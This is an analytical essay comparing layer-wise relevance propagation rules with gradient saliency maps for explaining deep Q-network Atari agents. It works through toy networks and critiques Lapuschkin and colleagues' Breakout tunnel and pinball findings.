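*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains an early version of this proof. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* generalises it to other activation functions, assuming ε is small enough to neglect. The ε rule always gives the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $f(z)/z$ replaces the derivative of each activation function $f$. For a ReLU unit, this ratio equals the derivative, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so the ratio becomes very large near zero, and the sigmoid maps in that paper's tests were useless.

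Constant terms, or biases, complicate the picture. If the denominator includes the constant $b_j$, the equality with gradient × input is exact, but conservation fails. Bach and colleagues show that the inputs of unit $j$ then receive only

$$R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right), \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$$

and the constant absorbs the rest (or adds relevance, if its sign is opposite to that of $z_j$). If one leaves the constant out of the denominator, as Lapuschkin and colleagues do, conservation holds but the equality is only approximate. A DQN has constants in every layer, so in general its basic-rule map cannot have both properties.

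Leaving out the constant may also explain a fault that users of the basic rule report. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, found its maps unrepresentative even for a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. They attribute this to division by sums close to zero. But the proof above shows that a small denominator does not cause this by itself, because a unit with a small output has proportionally little relevance to distribute.

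Leaving the constant out of the denominator can make the relevance values very large. Suppose a unit has contributions of 1.00 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.50, so its output is 0.52, and its relevance is also 0.52. With the constant in the denominator, the inputs get relevances of 1.00 and −0.98. Without it, the denominator is 0.02, and they get 26 and −25.48. The formula that Nyiri and Gibaru criticise omits the constant. Their alternative divides by the number of inputs instead, and satisfies conservation only up to a factor.

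Even with constants included, the basic rule inherits the gradient's noise, which is why *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as noisy for deep networks. If Lapuschkin and colleagues had used it on their Breakout agents, their relevance maps would have been roughly gradient maps multiplied by the frame. The contrast they found between gradient maps and relevance maps therefore comes largely from the rules they chose.

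### The combination for Atari agents

Lapuschkin and colleagues used the w² rule in the first layer and the α1β0 rule in all the others. A black pixel has the value 0, so α1β0 would give it no relevance, as would gradient × input. The w² rule can give relevance to every pixel. Their overview of the rules lists the flat rule as another option for the lowest layers.

Layer-wise relevance propagation gives one score to each of the 4 × 84 × 84 input numbers. The four scores at each screen position were added together, the sums were divided by the largest absolute value in the map, and the map was enlarged to the original 210 × 160 pixels. Dividing by the largest value makes each map easy to see, but it hides the size of the Q-value, because the brightest pixel gets the same colour whether the frame is worth 1 point or 20.

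The w² rule has a cost that a network with three pixels makes clear. The ball is at pixel 2 and the other two pixels are black, so $x = (0, 1, 0)$. The network computes

$$Q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 3x_3) = 1$$

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 (ball) | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| α1β0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w² | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The gradient peaks at pixel 3, the black pixel next to the ball, because brightening it would raise the Q-value most. The α1β0 rule gives all the relevance to the ball, the only thing that contributed to the Q-value. The w² rule gives 90% of the relevance to pixel 3. For a single unit, w² scores are the squared derivatives, here (0, 1, 9), scaled to add up to the Q-value.

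In a DQN, each first-layer unit takes input from a patch of 8 × 8 pixels in all four frames, or 256 numbers. The w² rule divides the unit's relevance among them in fixed proportions set by the filter weights, regardless of where the ball is in the patch. The layers above determine which units, and so which patches, receive relevance. The resulting map is blurred at the scale of the filter, and a bright spot may be up to 7 pixels away, horizontally or vertically, from the object that caused it.

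The three-pixel network is an unfavourable case, though. A trained network has 32 filters, and those that respond most strongly tend to have large weights where the ball is. Neighbouring patches also overlap, which evens out some of the pattern. The blurring still matters for judging whether relevance falls on an object or just beside it.

### Deep Taylor decomposition and the choice of w²

Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the w² rule as designed for the problem of black pixels, but Montavon and colleagues, who introduced it, derived it for inputs that can take any real value.

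Deep Taylor decomposition justifies LRP rules by comparing each unit's actual input with a root point, a reference input at which the unit's relevance would be zero. Each input's share of the relevance is its weight times the difference between its actual value and its value at the root point. Different restrictions on the root point give different rules. If inputs can take any value, the nearest root point gives the w² rule. If inputs cannot be negative, as is the case for the outputs of ReLU units, a search among non-negative inputs gives the α1β0 rule. The basic rule corresponds to an input of all zeros, which *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* points out is not a valid root point in general.

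For the three-pixel network, the nearest root point is $(0,\ 0.9,\ -0.3)$. The third pixel is black, with a value of 0, which is 0.3 higher than its value at the root point. Multiplying this difference by the pixel's weight of 3 gives its score of 0.9. The black pixel therefore gets a positive score for being brighter than a value darker than black, which no game frame can contain.

For pixels with fixed limits, Montavon and colleagues derived the box rule, which is restricted to images within those limits. In the three-pixel network, it gives (0, 1, 0), as α1β0 does. If the weight of pixel 3 were −3 instead of 3, the Q-value would still be 1, but the box rule would give (0, 0.25, 0.75). Pixel 3 would receive relevance for being black, because a bright pixel there would have switched the unit off. The w² rule gives (0, 0.1, 0.9) in both cases, because squaring removes the weight's sign. The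 box rule can also give relevance to black pixels, but only where a brighter pixel would have lowered the Q-value.

Montavon and colleagues compared the rules on a network with one hidden layer of 400 units, which had to detect whether an image of two handwritten digits side by side contained a 0, 1, 2 or 3. All the maps put most of their scores on the digit to be detected, but sensitivity analysis also put a considerable share on the image border, which contained no information. The w² maps were blurred and "not perfectly aligned with the data", while the box-rule maps were blurred but well aligned. The inventors of the two rules made this comparison by eye, on a far simpler network than a DQN, but it suggests that the Atari maps could have been sharper with a different rule in the first layer.

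### A more selective rule for game-playing agents

An α1β0 map can still highlight many parts of the input, because every positive contribution receives a share of the relevance. *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Huber, Schiller and André, 2019) proposes a variant for Atari agents that follows only the largest contribution. It cites research which found that when people explain things to each other, they prefer a few selected causes to a complete list.

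In the convolutional layers, their argmax rule passes all the relevance of a unit to the one input that contributed most:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \begin{cases} R_j & \text{if } i = \arg\max_{i'} z_{i'j} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If three inputs contributed 5, 4 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 10, α1β0 would give them relevances of 5, 4 and 1, while the argmax rule would give them 10, 0 and 0. Both rules conserve the total. The risk with the argmax rule is instability, because two nearly equal contributions can swap rank from one frame to the next, which moves all the relevance from one input to the other.

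Using this rule in every layer would leave only a few isolated pixels, so Huber and colleagues use α1β0 for the fully connected layers and for the final step to the pixels. Black pixels therefore always score zero in their maps, unlike in the maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues.

An extension of LRP to the dueling network divides the Q-value between the network's value and advantage streams in proportion to the positive part of each, because separate maps for the two streams would not add up to the Q-value. If the state value is 8 and the advantage is 2, the Q-value is 10, so the value stream receives 8 points and the advantage stream 2. The map shows the two streams in different colours.

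Huber and colleagues present one frame from each of three games. In Enduro, α1β0 marked the cars and the edge of the road, while the argmax rule marked only the cars just ahead. In Ms. Pac-Man, α1β0 highlighted nearly everything, while the argmax rule highlighted the area around the player. Showing only the 42 highest α1β0 scores worked about as well as the argmax rule in Space Invaders, but it left out the player's position in Ms. Pac-Man. This cut-off also breaks conservation.

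They also suggest, more boldly, that an optimal strategy may not need the obstacles that shelter the player's cannon, because the argmax map of the Space Invaders frame didn't mark them. This does not follow. The α1β0 map of the same frame highlighted all the obstacles, and the argmax rule discards smaller contributions by design. An object can be missing from an argmax map because something else contributed slightly more, so selective maps are less useful for showing what did not matter than for showing what mattered most.

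Later work outside games also builds sparsity into the backward pass. In *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024) prune the relevance as it moves through the network so that viewers don't have to separate relevant features from noise by eye.

### Cost and software

An LRP map takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much work as a gradient map. A perturbation map that tests every fifth pixel in each direction needs 289 forward passes for an 84 × 84 frame. But LRP needs the weights and the recorded output of every unit, so nobody can apply it to an agent whose internals are secret. A perturbation map can be made by feeding in frames and reading the agent's output.

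LRP lacks implementation invariance, so its map also depends on how the network is written. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two consecutive linear layers, which compute the same function as a single merged layer but need careful handling under some rules. The paper's software, Zennit, temporarily rewrites such a network in a standard form before computing the map. The 2015 DQN has a ReLU after every layer but the last, so this particular problem doesn't arise.

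Zennit works with PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. It lets PyTorch run its normal backward pass but replaces the gradient in each layer with relevance. Users assign rules by type of layer. One preset, based on published recommendations, uses ε for fully connected layers, γ for convolutional layers and the box rule at the input. None of these assignments matches the choices Lapuschkin and colleagues made for Atari. The toolbox they used is no longer maintained.

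Not all software offers this choice. Captum, another PyTorch package, provides only the ε rule, according to Anders and colleagues. For a ReLU agent, this rule produces a map close to gradient × input, so two researchers who both report using LRP on the same agent may have calculated their maps quite differently.

### Newer kinds of network

*Improving explainability of deep RL in Robotics* (Taghian, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) also took LRP beyond Atari, using it on reinforcement learning agents that control robots. The larger technical change has been the move to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

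The rules for ordinary weighted sums still work in a transformer, but attention and layer normalisation need special treatment. An attention layer computes some of its weights from the input, so a contribution is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, and it is unclear how to divide the credit between them. A common solution is to treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a layer's values and divides them by their spread. The rule in Julia-XAI's package divides relevance according to the values after the subtraction, and the spread cancels out of the fractions it uses.

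*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) computes the ε rule for the linear layers of language models as gradient × input, with ε set to zero. This avoids the rule's fractions and removes the need for an arbitrary ε that could dampen the result.

Settings that suit one design may not suit another. Julia-XAI's software sets γ to 0.25 by default. For SwinV2-Tiny, a transformer that classifies images, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* finds that 10 is too low and 1,000 is suitable. At 1,000, the γ rule is almost the same as α1β0, the old positive-only rule, which therefore still has some support in a much newer kind of network.

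## What happened when both were applied to the same Breakout agents?

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two methods by following Breakout agents through training and measuring how much of each heatmap fell on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel. Few researchers have measured agents' heatmaps in this way. Beylier and colleagues knew of only one other systematic, quantitative study before their own.

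### One recorded game and 1,200 networks

The researchers trained the 2015 DQN on Breakout six times. Each run lasted 200 epochs of 100,000 weight updates, and they saved a copy of the network after every epoch. That gave them 1,200 networks, ranging in skill from beginner to expert.

All of these networks received the same frames. The researchers had a fully trained network play one game for 2,000 frames and took 500 early frames and 500 late ones, though their plot captions mention only a sequence of 500. For each saved network and each frame, they drew a map for the action that network rated highest.

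If each network had played its own games instead, those early in training would almost never have reached a screen with a tunnel, and there would have been nothing to measure. Fixed frames can show whether a network's Q-value depends on a tunnel before the agent can dig one. Beylier and colleagues also point out that any change in the maps during training must come from the network's weights, because the images stay the same. The drawback is that many of the networks were evaluating screens they would not have reached themselves.

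The researchers marked three regions in each frame:

- **Ball:** a rectangle around the ball with a margin of two pixels on every side. They measured it only while the ball was below the bricks, so that relevance on the bricks would not count towards the ball.
- **Paddle:** a rectangle with the same margin. They measured it only when it did not overlap the ball's rectangle.
- **Tunnel:** all pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall where the bricks had gone.

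For each region they calculated the relative relevance, which is the mean score per pixel in the region divided by the mean score per pixel in the whole frame:

$$r = \frac{R_{\text{obj}} / n_{\text{obj}}}{R_{\text{frame}} / n_{\text{frame}}}$$

Here $R$ is the sum of the scores in the region or the frame, and $n$ is its number of pixels.

Suppose the frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, the ball's rectangle has 6 × 6 = 36, and the network predicts a Q-value of 10. If 1 of these 10 points falls inside the rectangle, then

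$$r = \frac{1/36}{10/7056} = 19.6$$

so a pixel in the rectangle has on average 19.6 times the score of a pixel in the frame. If the Q-value were 20 and the ball received 2 points, $r$ would still be 19.6. This is why the researchers divided by the frame's total: better-trained networks tend to predict higher Q-values and therefore have more relevance to hand out.

For a given share of the relevance, smaller objects have a higher $r$. A 72-pixel tunnel that received the same 10% of the relevance would have an $r$ of only 9.8. Following one object's curve through training is therefore safer than comparing the heights of different objects' curves.

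### Ball, paddle, tunnel

In the relevance maps, the ball became prominent before the networks could play even moderately well, and the paddle followed a few epochs later. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this order to how soon each object affects the score. The ball's position and direction directly indicate that points or a lost turn are coming, whereas the paddle matters only because it keeps the ball in play for later points.

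The tunnel took much longer to gain relevance. The agents began trying to dig tunnels after roughly 40 epochs, and the tunnel's relative relevance rose until about epoch 80, then stayed nearly constant. (The plot's caption puts the shift at epoch 50.) Because the frames were fixed, the rise cannot simply reflect more frequent tunnels in the agents' own games.

The researchers also suggest that the convolutional filters learned early on to respond to the ball and paddle, while the upper layers could not yet turn this information into good moves. Knowing this would help find faults, because it would distinguish a network that fails to detect objects from one that detects them but plays badly. But a map of the input pixels alone cannot show which layers had learned, and the researchers did not examine the layers separately.

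They then varied the network's design and the size of its replay memory. The standard memory holds 1 million game states.

| Agent | Ball and paddle | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 network, standard memory | Ball first, paddle a few epochs later | Rises from about epoch 40 to 80 |
| 2013 network (two convolutional layers) | About 5 epochs later than in the 2015 network | Rises in two steps and ends higher |
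| Small network (three convolutional layers, no hidden fully connected layer) | Very early | Does not become a focus |
| 2015 network, memory of 50,000 states | Not discussed | Rises earlier and more gradually, ends less concentrated |
| 2015 network, memory of 5 million states | Not discussed | Rises later and more abruptly, ends more concentrated |

The small network is the most informative of these. It followed the ball with the paddle but returned only three balls out of four, and it never learned the tunnel strategy. Its LRP maps gave the tunnel little weight, which is some evidence that LRP does not highlight a gap in the wall whenever there is one. That was a reasonable worry, because the w² rule gives relevance to black pixels regardless of what they show. The control is imperfect because removing a layer also changes how LRP distributes relevance.

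Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the 2013 network's late start to its shallower convolutional part, which they think slows object recognition without preventing higher-level strategies. But this network also has half as many filters in each of its two convolutional layers and half as many hidden units (256 instead of 512), so depth may not be the cause.

They think memory size matters because a very large memory stays full of unskilled early games for a long time, which delays the tunnel strategy. A small memory discards those games sooner but cannot hold enough skilled play to teach the strategy properly. The delay is plausible because, if the agent stores one new state per weight update, a memory of 5 million states takes 50 epochs to fill, and nothing is discarded before then. The researchers did not test this explanation, for instance by deleting the early games from a large memory.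 Beylier and colleagues later connected replay memories with another feature of agents' maps, a strong emphasis on the bricks.

### Relevance over the course of a game

The curves average over many frames, so they do not show how a map changes during a game. To see these changes, Lapuschkin and colleagues watched a trained agent play and described three phases.

Early in the game, nearly all the relevance was on the ball. The paddle received strong relevance only briefly, when the falling ball was already close to it, and the area around the bricks had weak, even relevance. The ball doubles its speed when it hits an exposed brick in the third row. From then on, relevance appeared on the leftmost column of bricks as well as on the ball, and the agent aimed there. Once the tunnel through the bricks was open, strong relevance appeared across the area above the wall, where the ball could score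 repeatedly.

The cloud is the best evidence that the maps show more than ball tracking, because it remained even when the ball was below the wall. It does not count towards the tunnel's curve, since the tunnel region contains only cleared pixels in the two side columns, not the space above the bricks.

The researchers showed a whole sequence in one picture by adding up each relevance map along its rows, which gives one number for each height on the screen. They set the resulting columns side by side, with time running from left to right. The ball's path appears as a zigzag, and the paddle stays at the bottom. The traces narrowed as training went from 2 to 20 to 200 epochs, with more of the relevance falling on a smaller part of the frame.

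Below each picture they plotted how far apart the network's Q-values were:

$$\Delta q = \frac{q_{max} - q_{min}}{q_{max}}$$

If the four Q-values are 10.0, 9.9, 9.9 and 9.8, then $\Delta q$ is 0.02 and the choice of move hardly matters. If the lowest Q-value is 7.0 instead, $\Delta q$ is 0.3.

After 2 epochs, $\Delta q$ fluctuated strongly with no recognisable pattern. By epoch 20 it had distinct peaks, and by epoch 200 it was close to zero except when a falling ball reached the height at which the agent had to act. The peaks grew once the ball sped up, since a wrong move then left less time to recover. One would hope to see this pattern in a competent player. However, for most of the game the Q-value of the chosen action is almost the same as those of the other three, which limits what a map of that Q-value can show about the choice.

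The researchers also grouped the relevance maps automatically, using spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks the maps and puts similar ones together. They applied it to 931 moments from about 95 seconds of Breakout and found two or three groups. The largest covered the early game, when the wall was mostly intact, and a clearly separate one covered the end, when the agent had opened the tunnel and got the ball above the wall. The raw frames split into many more groups, mostly stretches of neighbouring moments, so the relevance maps followed the phase of the game more closely than the frames did. The researchers did not group any gradient maps, so it is unknown whether those would have separated the phases too.

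### The same measurements with gradient maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues used sensitivity analysis to repeat two of these analyses: the curves for the ball, paddle and tunnel, and the pictures of height against time. They kept the same networks and recorded game but replaced each pixel's relevance with the length of its gradient across the four frames. They concluded that the gradient maps were less local, less sparse and less well aligned with the game objects.

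The high scores in the gradient maps moved with the ball but were spread over the area around it rather than concentrated on the ball itself. In the images of height against time, the ball's rise and fall were still visible but far more blurred than with LRP.

A likely cause of this difference is how each calculation treats units that are only just active. For example, a unit with an output of 0.01 and a weight of 5 adds 0.05 to the Q-value, while a unit with an output of 2 and a weight of 1 adds 2. The α1β0 rule therefore gives the barely active unit about 2% of the relevance. In the gradient calculation, that unit sends back a signal of 5 and the other sends back a signal of 1, so weakly active units all over the frame can contribute heavily to a gradient map. The size of the first filters cannot explain the difference, because both calculations pass through the same 8 × 8 filters.

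The way the researchers displayed the pictures may also have mattered. They brightened the LRP pictures by taking the square root of each normalised score, so a score at 4% of the maximum appears at 20%. They mention this only for LRP. If they brightened the gradient pictures too, some of the visible blur comes from the brightening, which blurs a diffuse map more than a concentrated one.

There is no measurement of how the two methods' maps differ in sparsity. Relative relevance shows how much of a map's total falls on the ball, paddle and tunnel, but not how few pixels carry most of that total. A map with all its weight on two pixels of the score display would be very sparse but put none on those three objects. The share of the total carried by the top 1% of pixels would have measured sparsity directly.

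Any such number would also depend on the choice of scale. In the three-pixel network that showed the drawback of the w² rule, the derivatives were 0, 1 and 3. The last pixel gets 75% of the total if these are used as plain gradient lengths and 90% if they are squared. The w² rule uses squared weights, whereas the gradient maps in this comparison used unsquared lengths, so squaring may explain part of the difference in sparsity. The researchers could still see the difference by eye. *Description of Supplementary Files* describes the gradient maps in the Breakout video as "noisy and hard to interpret", while LRP distinctly highlights the ball, the tunnel and the paddle.

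**Object alignment.** The gradient maps gave more weight to the area around the ball than to the ball itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted the peak in these maps as showing where the ball would have to be to change the Q-value most, rather than where it actually is.

The reading fits the definition of a gradient but goes a little beyond the calculation, because moving the ball changes several pixels by a large amount. Since the map omits the gradient's sign, a peak may also mark a place where a ball would lower the Q-value. The researchers could have tested their reading by redrawing the ball at the peak and running the network again, but they do not report doing so.

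Some of the high scores beside the ball may also belong to where it was a moment earlier. The network receives four frames, with a moving ball in a different position in each, and the researchers merged the four layers of each map into one. Merging cannot fully explain the scores, because the researchers did the same with the relevance maps, and those lined up better.

The agents learned to dig tunnels and their relevance maps changed accordingly, but the gradient maps did not respond to the tunnel in any of the six training runs. This is the clearest result of the comparison, because it was consistent across runs and does not depend on judging how much blur is too much. It does not show that the gradients were wrong, however, since slightly brightening a cleared pixel may have had little effect on the Q-value.

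It is unclear how far these results generalize, because the comparison covers one game and one learning algorithm, and all the test frames came from a single recording. The six runs show that the pattern does not depend on one lucky network, but the evidence for it consists of curves and pictures, without statistical tests.

The comparison was also uneven. The researchers tested one version of LRP, which they had put together for Atari with a special rule for black pixels, against only the plainest form of sensitivity analysis, without SmoothGrad's averaging or any other refinement. They report no separate results for the flat rule, their other option for the lowest layers, or for the basic rule, whose maps would have been closer to gradient maps.

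Lapuschkin and colleagues had a stake in the outcome, too. Five of the six also wrote the paper that introduced deep Taylor decomposition and the w² rule, and Lapuschkin, then named Bach, was the first author of the original paper on LRP. This may explain why the weaker method got less tuning, but it is no reason to doubt the measurements, which others can repeat with the published code.

### The pinball agent and the stalled game

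Lapuschkin and colleagues report two further findings about Atari agents, but they based both on LRP relevance maps and did not repeat the analyses with gradients. Their Breakout recording shows both LRP and gradient heatmaps, while their Video Pinball recording shows only LRP heatmaps. Their work therefore doesn't establish whether sensitivity analysis would have missed what LRP found.

The pinball agent, which steered the ball by nudging the table and never used the flippers, had a two-stage strategy. At first, relevance fell on the ball and on a pipe at the top right. The agent sent the ball through this pipe four times, which earned it an extra ball. During this stage, some relevance also fell on a row of icons at the bottom of the screen, which change with each pass and so work as a counter. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved from the icons to a pipe at the top left. The agent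 then sent the ball through that pipe repeatedly, scoring each time and building up a bonus that the game awards when the player loses the ball.

The maps shifted suddenly from one pipe to the other just as the agent changed its behaviour, which makes it credible that they tracked something real. The claim that the agent ignored the flippers is less secure than it looks. With α1β0, an object that only lowers the Q-value gets no relevance in the layers above the input, so a dark flipper does not prove that the flipper had no effect on the network's output. An obvious test is to erase the flippers and see whether the agent plays as before. The researchers ran a similar test elsewhere in the paper, on an image classifier that relied on a copyright tag to recognise horses. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the classifier's confidence in the horse label fell sharply. They report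 no such test for the pinball agent, although it clearly managed to play without moving the flippers.

The other finding is that a fully trained Breakout agent could stall its own game. If it lost the ball late in the game while the paddle was far from the centre, it often did not press "fire" to get a new one. The agent normally made one move in ten at random, so a random "fire" eventually restarted the game, but without random moves it stayed stuck.

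The researchers traced one such case. The agent moved the paddle right to catch a falling ball, and the relevance on the paddle peaked about ten steps before the halt. There was a smaller peak when the ball slipped past. After that, the paddle was half hidden at the edge of the screen and had almost no relevance. It could not move any further, so the picture stayed the same, and the network therefore kept choosing "right".

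The researchers suspect that the agent had seen too few nearly cleared screens in training to know what to do, an explanation that doesn't depend on a heatmap. LRP adds the observation that the network had lost track of the paddle. That may well be true, but the researchers plotted the paddle's total relevance, not its relevance per pixel. A half-hidden paddle has fewer visible pixels, so its total could fall even if the network were still tracking it.

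This failure also affects how strongly the tunnel suggests that the agent understands the game. Lapuschkin and colleagues consider two views. One is that digging a tunnel is an advanced strategy, because the agent has to prepare a favourable position many moves ahead. The other is that the only intelligence lies in the design of the training, which rewards delayed gains and so leads to tunnels without any understanding of the game. They think the stalled games support the second view, because the agent had learned early in training to press "fire" after losing a ball but did not do so when it lost one on an emptier screen.

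## Why does the tunnel appear in relevance maps and not in gradient maps?

Lapuschkin and colleagues think the tunnel is missing from gradient maps because the gradient cannot indicate game elements that are important to the network in themselves. The formulas also allow for a network whose Q-value does not depend on the tunnel at all, in which case the relevance map is misleading. Both cases are possible in networks small enough to check by hand, but this doesn't establish which is true of a trained DQN, and few measurements bear on that question.

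### A tunnel that matters but has no gradient

Take a network with one input, $t$, the number of bricks cleared from a side column:

$$Q = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$$

The Q-value rises from 0 to 1 when the first brick is removed and stays at 1 as more are removed. At $t = 2$, the two units output 2 and 1. A small change in $t$ changes both outputs by the same amount, so the gradient is $1 - 1 = 0$. Yet the whole Q-value depends on the missing bricks, because putting both back would reduce it to 0. Researchers use the term saturation when the gradient is 0 despite such a dependence.

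The α1β0 rule gives $t$ a relevance of 1 because it ignores the second unit, which lowers the Q-value, and passes all the relevance to the first unit, whose only input is $t$. If trained agents work like this, the tunnel in Breakout appears only in the relevance maps because an open tunnel is a settled condition, which α1β0 can pick up and a gradient cannot.

LRP does not always have this advantage. If the denominator includes the constants, the basic rule sends $t$ a relevance of 2 through one unit and −2 through the other, for a total of 0, and the constant −1 receives the remaining relevance of 1. If the constants are left out, $t$ gets 1. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) object that the original LRP rules amount to gradient × input, which does not solve the saturation problem.

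Even α1β0 succeeds only if the network computes the function in a suitable way. For any possible number of cleared bricks, the function above equals $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-t)$, the example that Sundararajan and colleagues use against gradients. At $t = 2$ the only hidden unit in this version is off, so $t$ receives no relevance. Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that handle flat regions, but here α1β0 handles only one of the two versions. A network that detects bricks rather than gaps would resemble the second version. Its detectors would switch off as the column emptied, and both maps could stay dark there even if refilling the column would greatly change the Q-value.

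Saturation does occur in large networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measured it in an image classifier by scaling each image's brightness from zero to its normal level. It reports that, for most images, the score of the top class had levelled off by the time brightness reached a fifth of normal. The result does not transfer directly to a DQN, because a classifier's score cannot exceed 1 and a Q-value has no built-in ceiling.

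A feature can disappear from a gradient map even when its gradient is not exactly zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a curve that rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1. The paper treats saturation as a property of the function's local shape, so it can affect any method that uses only the function's behavior very close to the input.

There is some reason to expect saturation in Breakout, because once the ball can get behind the wall, removing one more brick adds little to the value. Zahavy and colleagues saw the value rise as their agent cleared the column, which suggests that large changes to the column matter, but the ball, the score and the rest of the wall were changing at the same time.

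Saturation can also mislead someone who tests the network by altering the frame. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Similarly, putting back one of the two bricks in the tunnel example leaves the Q-value at 1. Someone who put back only one brick at a time would conclude that the tunnel had no effect, so a fair test has to refill the whole gap.

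### A tunnel that has relevance but no effect

Now let $t = 1$ stand for an open tunnel and $b = 1$ for a ball in play, in a network that computes

$$Q = \mathrm{ReLU}(2t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2t) + b$$

The first two terms always cancel, so the Q-value is 1 with or without the tunnel, and the gradient for $t$ is correctly 0. The α1β0 rule, however, drops the −2 and keeps only the positive contributions, 2 from the tunnel and 1 from the ball, so the tunnel gets two thirds of the relevance.

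| | Saturation | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for $t$ | 0 | 0 |
| Basic LRP, constants in the denominator | 0 | 0 |
| α1β0 relevance of $t$ | 1 | 2/3 |
| Change in $Q$ when $t$ is set to 0 | −1 | 0 |

In both cases the gradient map is dark at the tunnel and the relevance map is bright, as they are for the Breakout agents. Comparing the two maps therefore cannot show whether the agent uses the tunnel. To find out, someone has to run the network with a different $t$.

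Some attribution methods have such a comparison built in. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) compares each unit's output on the actual input with its output on a reference input, and divides the difference in the network's output among the inputs. With $t = 0$ as the reference, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give the tunnel 1 in the saturation example and 0 in the cancellation example. For Breakout, the reference would have to be the same frame with the column's bricks restored. The usual reference for images is all black, and a black tunnel would not differ from it.

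The two examples look alike on the maps because both contain signals that cancel. Under the rules used for Atari, a pixel can receive relevance only if some first-layer unit that covers it is active and connects to the Q-value through active units and positive weights. A gradient signal travels along the same route, so if the pixel's gradient is zero, signals along other routes must cancel that signal. This has many chances to happen in a DQN because each pixel away from the edges of the frame lies under four positions of each of the 32 filters, so its gradient adds up signals from as many as 128 units. Those signals can be positive or negative, whereas the relevance from those units is never negative.

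However, the tunnel could also look blank in a gradient map without any cancellation. As with the blur around the ball, the gradient is larger through barely active units with large weights than through strongly active units with small ones. A patch full of bright bricks could activate a unit much more strongly than a ball one or two pixels across, so a unit that responds to the wall could add more to the Q-value than one that responds to the ball and still pass back a much smaller gradient. On the relative scale that Lapuschkin and colleagues used, a small gradient at the tunnel would be hard to tell from zero. The unscaled gradients would help to distinguish the two.

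Tests on other Breakout agents give some reason to think the tunnel may be irrelevant. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* describes a heatmap whose bright spot did not follow the tunnel when the experimenters moved it, and *Toybox* (2019) reports agents that hit the ball to predictable places however the bricks were arranged.

### Black pixels under wide filters

A cleared brick leaves black pixels, to which the α1β0 rule would assign no relevance. Except when the ball was inside the gap, essentially all the tunnel's relevance therefore depends on using the w² rule in the first layer. The pixels' blackness does not explain why the tunnel is absent from the gradient maps, because a black pixel can still have a large derivative. The gradient maps were brightest on pixels beside the ball, and most of those were black.

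The w² rule divides a unit's relevance over its whole patch, so it matters what else the patch contains. A Breakout brick is 8 pixels wide on a screen of 160. The agents' code, deep_q_rl, squeezes the full width into 84 pixels, as *Frame Skipping and Preprocessing for Deep Q Networks on Atari 2600 Games* (2016) explains. That leaves 4.2 pixels per brick. The side wall of the court has the same width, so the leftmost column of bricks runs from 4.2 to 8.4 pixels from the edge. The first-layer filters are 8 pixels wide and start at 0, 4, 8 and so on. Three positions overlap a tunnel on the left:

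| Filter position (pixels from the left edge) | Side wall | Tunnel | Columns further in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 4 to 12 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 8 to 16 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

The right side mirrors the left. Every filter that covers the tunnel also covers part of the side wall or the positions of the neighbouring bricks.

Suppose a unit at the middle position responds to brightness, with equal positive weights across its patch. When the outer column is gone, the unit's output comes almost entirely from the second column. The w² rule still assigns the tunnel 4.2/8 of the unit's relevance, or about 53%, while α1β0 would assign it none. Refilling the gap would make the unit more active. If the unit raises the Q-value, the map would highlight the tunnel even though the tunnel lowers the Q-value.

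Trained filters do not have equal weights, so this calculation shows what can happen, not how often it happens. Filter width alone also cannot explain why the tunnel's relevance rose late in training, or why the tunnel never became a focus in the small network, whose first-layer filters are the same size. Training must have made units near the edge of the wall more relevant, but we cannot tell from the curves whether those units respond to the gap, the next column of bricks or the side wall.

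Two details of the measurement add to the uncertainty. The tunnel region includes cleared pixels even before the gap goes all the way through. Lapuschkin and colleagues also do not mention excluding frames in which the ball was inside the tunnel, so some of the ball's relevance may count towards the tunnel's. This would probably raise the curve from early in training, because the networks learned to follow the ball first, so it does not readily explain the late rise.

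The bright cloud above the wall has the same problem. After scaling, the space between the bricks and the ceiling is only about ten pixels high, and the w² rule can place relevance up to seven pixels away from whatever activated the unit. Some of the cloud could therefore come from the top row of bricks or the ceiling.

Using the box rule of Montavon and colleagues in the first layer would separate some of these cases without new training. The rule assigns no relevance to the black gap for the brightness detector, but it assigns some for a unit that a bright pixel in the gap would suppress. If the tunnel stayed bright under the box rule, the evidence that the network responds to the gap itself would be much stronger.

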